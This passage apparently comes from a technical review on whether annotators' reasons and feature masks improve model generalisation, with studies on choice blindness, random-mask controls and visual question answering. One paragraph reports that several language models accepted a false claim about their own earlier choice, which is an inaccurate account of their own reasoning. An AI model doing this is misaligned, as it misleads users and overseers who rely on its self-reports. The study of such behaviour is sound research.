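Separate models for each person make sense only if the differences between people are stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using two datasets in which the same four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. In one dataset, they judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. For the pair "He's a bad lot" and "He's a dishonest person", one annotator wrote that bad people can be both honest and dishonest.

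The researchers trained a classifier to identify the annotator from a label and explanation. Even after they subtracted much of the information about the sentences themselves, it was right about 57% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging 50 examples from the same person raised its accuracy to 96%. Each annotator therefore had consistent habits that were hard to see in any one explanation.

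Some of those habits are stylistic, such as writing long explanations or often using "might", and aren't evidence of priorities. People were still almost perfectly identifiable from grouped examples after the researchers removed what simple measures of style could predict. Even so, the researchers interpret the result as reflecting a mixture of reasoning and writing habits.

They also trained language models to imitate each annotator by preferring that person's explanation to another annotator's for the same item. For the sentence task, they required both explanations to have the same label, so the model had to learn from the reasons. For one of the trained models, a separate language model matched a single imitation to the right annotator 32.8% of the time, up from 30.0% without this preference training. The imitations were much easier to recognise in groups. The study had only four annotators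 per dataset, so it can't show how well this would work for the hundreds of people who label a typical preference dataset.

### Reasons composed afterwards

All these methods would reveal less about people's priorities if annotators made up their reasons after choosing. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants noticed 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

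One participant chose an answer explaining that people linked Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The next page swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". When participants missed a swap, their justifications were no different in length or timing from genuine ones, so a developer couldn't use either to filter them out.

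Older experiments that Wu cites found much the same thing. In one by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Wu's result shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but not that their reasons are usually invented. Some justifications on swapped trials still described the answer the person had originally chosen. Participants' preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. People may be more likely to notice a swap when they care about the outcome.

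Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare annotators' written explanations with the features that differed between the answers. It matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of those features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that didn't differ. These matches can't show whether an explanation gives the cause of the annotator's choice or a later justification, because someone who invents a reason afterwards will also look for a visible difference.

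A better test is whether people's reasons help to predict their other choices. They did in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment with moral dilemmas, which suggests that reasons given after a choice can contain real information about preferences. Part of the gain in prediction might come from people trying to stay consistent with inferences they had just approved. Wu cites experiments in which people who had unknowingly defended a swapped choice later favoured it.

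Reasons written by language models are no more reliable. Wu told 15 models, without pressuring them, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 1.5% of cases when its original reasoning was still in the conversation and in 51.7% when it had given only its choice, apparently because it had been checking the claim against its earlier text.

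Whether an annotator's stated reason is the real one matters more for some uses than for others. If an annotator marks a wrong number of days in an answer and the rewrite corrects it, the answer improves whether or not the error influenced the annotator's choice. A reward model meant to learn one person's priorities depends much more on the stated reasons being the real ones. Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose. CH-Wang and colleagues came close to this by having annotators mark both answers before deciding which was better.

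## Whether feature guidance improves generalisation

Masks, corrections and reasons are worth collecting for training only if the resulting models do better on new data. A rise in accuracy after guidance isn't enough to show that the guidance worked, because any extra loss term changes how a network learns, regardless of what the annotator said. The annotator could also have spent the same time labelling more examples, which might have improved accuracy as much.

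### What a convincing test needs

The test data must come from conditions where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The corrected sugar beet network, for example, did worse than the original on ordinary images, so testing on those alone would have made the wrong network look better. Scores under the original conditions are still useful because they show how much the guidance reduces performance there.

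A second comparison replaces each of the person's masks with a random one of the same size. Suppose a classifier scores 60% without guidance, 70% with the person's masks and 69% with random ones. Nearly all of the gain then comes from the penalty itself, perhaps because it stops the network from fitting its training data so closely, an effect called regularisation. Random masks can also lower the score, so the person's masks need to beat training without guidance as well. If the scores were 60%, 60% and 50%, the person's masks would beat the random ones but give no improvement over training without guidance.

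The remaining comparison is between feature guidance and extra labels that take the same time to collect. Suppose labelling a photograph takes five seconds and marking its background takes ten. In the time it takes to mark 100 backgrounds, someone could label 200 more photographs. If one new photograph in 100 shows a husky on snow, the extra labels would include about two counterexamples, and in the wolf table one was enough to fix the rule. If the new photographs have the same flaw as the old ones, the extra labels would not help. Few studies make this comparison. Zaidan and colleagues' timed study of film reviews comes close, but it didn't test the classifiers on reviews from a different source.

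### Why a correct constraint should help

Learning theory treats training as a search through a set of possible models. A person's guidance removes the models that violate it, and choosing reliably from a smaller set takes fewer examples.

A linear model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a label is a weighted sum of ten features plus random noise with a variance of 1, and seven of the features have a true weight of zero. The features are independent and normally distributed, also with a variance of 1. Least squares picks the weights that give the smallest total squared error on the training examples. Its average squared error on new data then exceeds the unavoidable noise by

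d / (n − d − 1),

where d is the number of weights to estimate and n is the number of examples. With all ten features, it takes 111 examples to bring this excess down to 0.1. If someone correctly marks the seven irrelevant features, their weights must be zero, d falls to three, and 34 examples are enough. Masked IRL's saving in demonstrations is a gain of this kind.

The guided model is also less affected by changed conditions. If the seven irrelevant features vary twice as widely in the new data, small errors in their weights add four times as much error to the predictions. The excess error of the ten-feature model with 111 examples rises from 0.10 to 0.31, while the guided model's error stays the same. The constraint also resolves cases like the wolf table, which more examples of the same kind can't resolve.

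A wrong constraint excludes the right model from the set, and more data can't correct this. The table shows the excess error when someone marks the seven irrelevant features, and mistakenly one relevant feature, as irrelevant.

| Training examples | No constraint | Correct constraint | Also bans a feature with weight 0.2 | Also bans a feature with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 4.32 |
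| 111 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 4.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 4.01 |

Banning a strong feature severely harms generalisation at any sample size. Banning a weak feature is worthwhile with 34 examples but not with 1,000. Imprecise guidance is therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

Under the same model, a random mask of the right size should usually do serious harm. Of the 120 ways to mark seven features out of ten, only one leaves all three relevant features unmarked, and a random mask excludes 2.1 of them on average. If random masks help as much as human ones, the benefit can't come from excluding wrong models in this way.

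In a neural network, unlike a linear model, a constraint that holds on the marked inputs may fail on others. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) formalises this problem. It defines an explanation as a function that maps a model and an input to a vector, such as the gradient, and a constraint as a limit on which vectors are acceptable. The number of inputs needed is the smallest sample size at which some learning rule can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that satisfies the constraint on new inputs, on average and to within a slack τ. Some slack can protect against small mistakes. In the linear example, allowing weights of up to 0.2 on the marked features would keep the right model in the set if its weight on the banned feature were 0.2, but not if it were 2.

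### Planted features

Guidance works best when researchers plant the spurious feature themselves. Ross and colleagues' loss did very well on Decoy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with added grey patches. The researchers knew exactly where the patch was, it didn't overlap the digit, and the digit alone was enough to classify the image, but few real problems meet all three conditions.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, planted a feature that was easier to learn than the task. Each image contained one or two crosses, and the network had to tell how many. In the 500 training images, a small box sat in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The test images reversed these positions. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random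 positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The plain network scored zero because it had learned only the box.

The masks came from the program that drew the crosses. All the methods that used them stopped the network from depending on the box, but not equally well. Two gradient penalties, GradMask and Ross and colleagues' loss, trained unstably and never reached the best performance. A simpler method scrambled the pixels outside the mask during training, so the box never appeared in the training images. The network trained this way generalised well, but its attributions still highlighted the box in the test images.

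In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) guided models with words instead of masks. They trained simulated agents to pick the odd one out of four objects. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by using any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained on rewards alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature.

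Other agents also had to predict a short explanation of each situation, which always referred to the same feature out of the three. The explanations didn't directly affect the reward, and the agents received none in the test. These agents chose the object that was unique in the explained feature more than 85% of the time, whichever feature it was. Choosing at random among the three unique objects would give 33%.

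This design is better than a comparison with random masks. All the agents had the same task and rewards, and only the content of the explanations differed. Regularisation might make an agent rely less on colour, but it can't make one agent rely on shape and another on texture. In separate experiments on related tasks, explanations drawn at random from other situations gave no benefit. Explanations that fitted the objects in the room but did not depend on what the agent was doing helped less than ones that did.

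Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents to work out for themselves which feature determined the reward. In each of three practice trials, an agent could make an object unique by changing its colour, shape or texture, then see whether choosing it earned a reward. It then had to choose correctly in a final trial where it couldn't change any objects. Only agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments.

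The program that ran the environment wrote all these explanations, so they were never wrong. The agents had no prior knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences. A person could hardly write that many, but a model that already understands language might need fewer.

### Three results from 2026

More recent experiments use photographs and molecules, but most of their guidance did not come from people marking what mattered. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present EGAT, which trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it (adversarial training) while pulling its Grad-CAM heat map towards a guide map. EGAT avoids annotation by using a greyscale copy of the image as the guide. This is a crude stand-in for relevance, because it would give the bright snow in the husky photographs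 a high score.

In one experiment, they replaced this guide with human-labelled ones, or added heavy random noise to it. The table gives accuracy on three collections of photographs after training on a fourth, Caltech101. (The original caption names a different training set, but the figures match the Caltech101 results elsewhere in the paper.)

| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
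| Plain | 28.1% | 34.7% | 48.0% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide with heavy noise | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide | 38.2% | 39.0% | 46.6% |
| EGAT, human-labelled guide | 40.2% | 45.4% | 56.8% |

Accuracy rises with the quality of the guide in every column, which is good evidence that the guide's content matters. The gap between plain training and EGAT is harder to interpret, because EGAT also adds adversarial training and blends pairs of images. The figures have no margins of error.

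EGAT's most striking gain was in accuracy under attack, which rose from 38.5% to 98.2% on Caltech101. The guide contributed little to this gain, since accuracy under attack was still 97.3% without the loss that compares heat maps with the guide. Across eight test sets, removing that loss raised accuracy under attack on five, lowered it on two and made no difference on one.

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a prediction can move when only the background changes:

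change in output ≤ gΔ + κΔ²/2.

Here g is the size of the gradient with respect to the background, Δ is how far the background moves, and κ limits how fast the gradient can change. Training the gradient to zero removes only the first term. If κ is 2 and the background moves by 0.8, the output could still change by up to 0.64.

The method in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) needs labels for the spurious feature but no masks. It trains one network to recognise the target, such as a dog's breed, and another to recognise the spurious feature, such as the background. A penalty discourages the two networks' Grad-CAM heat maps from overlapping. The guidance comes partly from the dataset's labels and partly from the second network.

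Accuracy here means accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handled worst. The natural comparison is GroupDRO, which uses the same labels but no heat maps, and gives the worst combination the most weight in training. Mean absolute error (MAE) and cosine similarity both measure how similar the heat maps are.

| Training | Dogs, hard version | Dogs, easy version | Birds | Faces |
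|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.9% | 84.1% | 23.7% | 39.6% |
| GroupDRO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| eX2L, MAE | 66.3% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| eX2L, cosine | 64.3% | 87.7% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

Feature guidance helps most clearly on the hard version of the dog images, where each breed appears on two backgrounds in training and on different ones in the test. Even there, results with MAE as the similarity measure varied widely over three runs, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Three other similarity measures did no better than plain training, and one scored only 38.0%. With a more powerful network, the lead of feature guidance over GroupDRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8.

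Much of the advantage over plain training comes from balanced sampling rather than feature guidance. GroupDRO and eX2L were both trained on every combination equally often, and the plain network was not. In preliminary tests on the birds, eX2L with MAE scored 85.7% with balanced sampling and 53.4% without it. Medina and colleagues did not report a test with shuffled background labels, which would have been equivalent to random masks.

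The third result concerns graph networks, which take linked points as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) applied a penalty like Ross and colleagues' to the points that shouldn't matter. For artificial graphs, where the label depended on whether the graph contained triangles or pentagons, the masks came from the program that generated the graphs. For two sets of real molecules, experts marked the relevant groups of atoms. The researchers sorted each dataset by a property such as molecular weight, divided it into quarters, then trained models on one quarter and tested them on the other three.

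With these masks, the main results were relative gains of 0.01% to 10.58%. But each figure is the best of the three test quarters, so performance may have fallen on the other two. If guidance had no effect and the results varied at random, the best of three independent changes would still be positive seven times in eight, or for about 28 of the 32 main figures. All 32 were positive, which is more than chance would predict, but the typical gain must be smaller than the published one.

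Under the same scoring method, a negative figure means that the guided network did worse on all three test quarters. This happened with the experts' masks for one set of molecules, when the researchers trained a different type of graph network on either of the two heavier quarters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the marked atoms may not have covered everything that predicted the label, or that the masks interfered with how this type of network combines information.

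They also tried masks from eight automatic explanation methods. On the other set of molecules, most of these helped, but much less than the experts' masks, and one method's masks did harm for two of the four training quarters. On the triangle graphs, many of the automatic masks had no effect. The procedure reduced each explanation to a path of three linked points, which occurs almost everywhere in such graphs, so every point counted as relevant and there was nothing to penalise.

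### Random cues in visual question answering

None of these three studies included a control trained on random masks of the same size. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, that control overturned several earlier claims of success. Such models often guess from the question alone. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this because the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If the answer to "What sport is this?" is usually tennis in training and skiing in the test, a model that ignores the picture will do well in training and fail in the test.

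HINT, which rewards the use of relevant regions, and a similar method called SCR both improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by eight or nine points. HINT used maps of human attention, and SCR used people's written explanations. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong cues, either reversing people's scores so that the least relevant regions counted most or replacing the scores with random numbers.

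| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The kind of cue changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Models trained on people's cues and models trained on the others also got mostly the same questions right, with about 90% agreement. The researchers then dropped the cues and added a loss that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero. Applying this loss to just 1% of the training questions raised accuracy to 48.9%.

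Their explanation is that all these penalties stop the model from learning which answers usually go with which questions. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%. On a version of the dataset where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT and SCR with people's cues each lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model that had learned to look at the right region should not have lost so much accuracy.

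People's cues affected which regions the models relied on. With HINT, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones about 30% of the time, and with SCR about 20%. Both figures were higher than with the wrong cues. The models had apparently learned a little from people's cues, but this didn't improve their answers.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded with a method that passes the same control. It combines losses that train the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to be unsure when it sees only the irrelevant ones, and to give attributions that match the person's. The table shows accuracy on test questions whose mix of answers differs from that of the training questions.

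| Dataset | Source of guidance | No guidance | VisFIS | VisFIS with random guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | Known, from the program that drew the scenes | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | Objects named in the program behind each question | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | Where people looked | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Random guidance hurt performance, as the linear model predicts, and real guidance beat both random guidance and no guidance. Accuracy also rose on questions with the original mix of answers, so the gains from VisFIS did not come from the model losing what it had learned.

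However, some of the improvement needs no guidance. Training on pictures with random regions hidden raised accuracy to 39.1% on CLEVR-XAI and 29.3% on VQA-HAT. Real guidance added a further 4.7 points when it came from the drawing program and only 1.9 when it came from people. Guidance added 1.1 points for a stronger model that started at 73.8% on CLEVR-XAI. Most of the earlier methods that Ying and colleagues tested gave no significant improvement, and one lowered accuracy on VQA-HAT to 18.0%.

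Some of the failures may be due to the visual input. These models receive a list of objects that another program has detected, not raw pixels. If that program misses the skis, no cue can direct the model to them. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that both training and testing wrongly assume that the relevant information is present. They found that guidance can be much more effective when the test conditions correct for this.

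### Better attributions without better generalisation

Guidance can also improve generalisation without making a model's attributions look better. After the test with crosses, Viviano and colleagues tried the same methods on two chest X-ray tasks. In the first, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital collection and 10% from another, and the test data reversed these shares. The researchers masked the edges of the images, where the two collections differed visibly. In the second task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the spurious feature was whether the X-ray beam had entered through the patient's chest or back. The masks for this task came from boxes around the signs of disease.

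The table shows AUC on the test images and the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the attributions (input gradients) and the relevant region. ActDiff trains a network to represent an image the same way whether or not the pixels outside the mask are scrambled.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
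| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from far below chance to 0.68 but slightly reduced the overlap between its attributions and the disease. GradMask had the best attributions but did no better than chance. For the heart, scrambling gave the highest AUC without improving the attributions. Across all the training runs, AUC and overlap rose together for the crosses but not for the X-rays.

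One likely reason is that a mask can only remove a spurious feature that lies outside it. Hospitals may use different equipment and settings, which can affect the whole image, including the heart. The researchers tuned each method on images with the same reversed correlation as the test images, which someone building a real system might not have. Even with this advantage, Ross and colleagues' loss didn't help on either task.

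Guidance could also hurt performance when the X-rays had no spurious correlation to correct. In that setting, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for the heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia, while GradMask left both almost unchanged. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets with unusually large shifts, and they did not report results for random masks.

Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between good explanations and good answers. They tested how faithful each attribution was by hiding the regions it highlighted and checking whether the model became less confident. When attributions were faithful, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time for those that best matched a person's, and about 12.5% of the time for those that matched worst. When attributions were unfaithful, how well they matched a person's made almost no difference to accuracy.

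They then tested whether such checks could replace a test on shifted data. Across a large set of models, accuracy on familiar questions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted ones. Adding three measures of whether a model used the right regions didn't improve the prediction (0.85), and on their own these measures correlated at only 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02. A developer who wants to know whether guidance has made a model more robust therefore still needs data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer.
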